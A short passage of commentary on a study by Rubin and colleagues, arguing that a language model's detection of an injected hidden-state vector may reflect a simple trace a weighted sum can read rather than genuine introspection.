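The model therefore doesn't need a general ability to inspect its own computation to answer correctly. It may only have to read a trace that a weighted sum can detect. Rubin and colleagues don't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. A vector four times as long as a typical hidden state is also a much cruder signal than anything in ordinary processing. A model that can locate such a change may still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.
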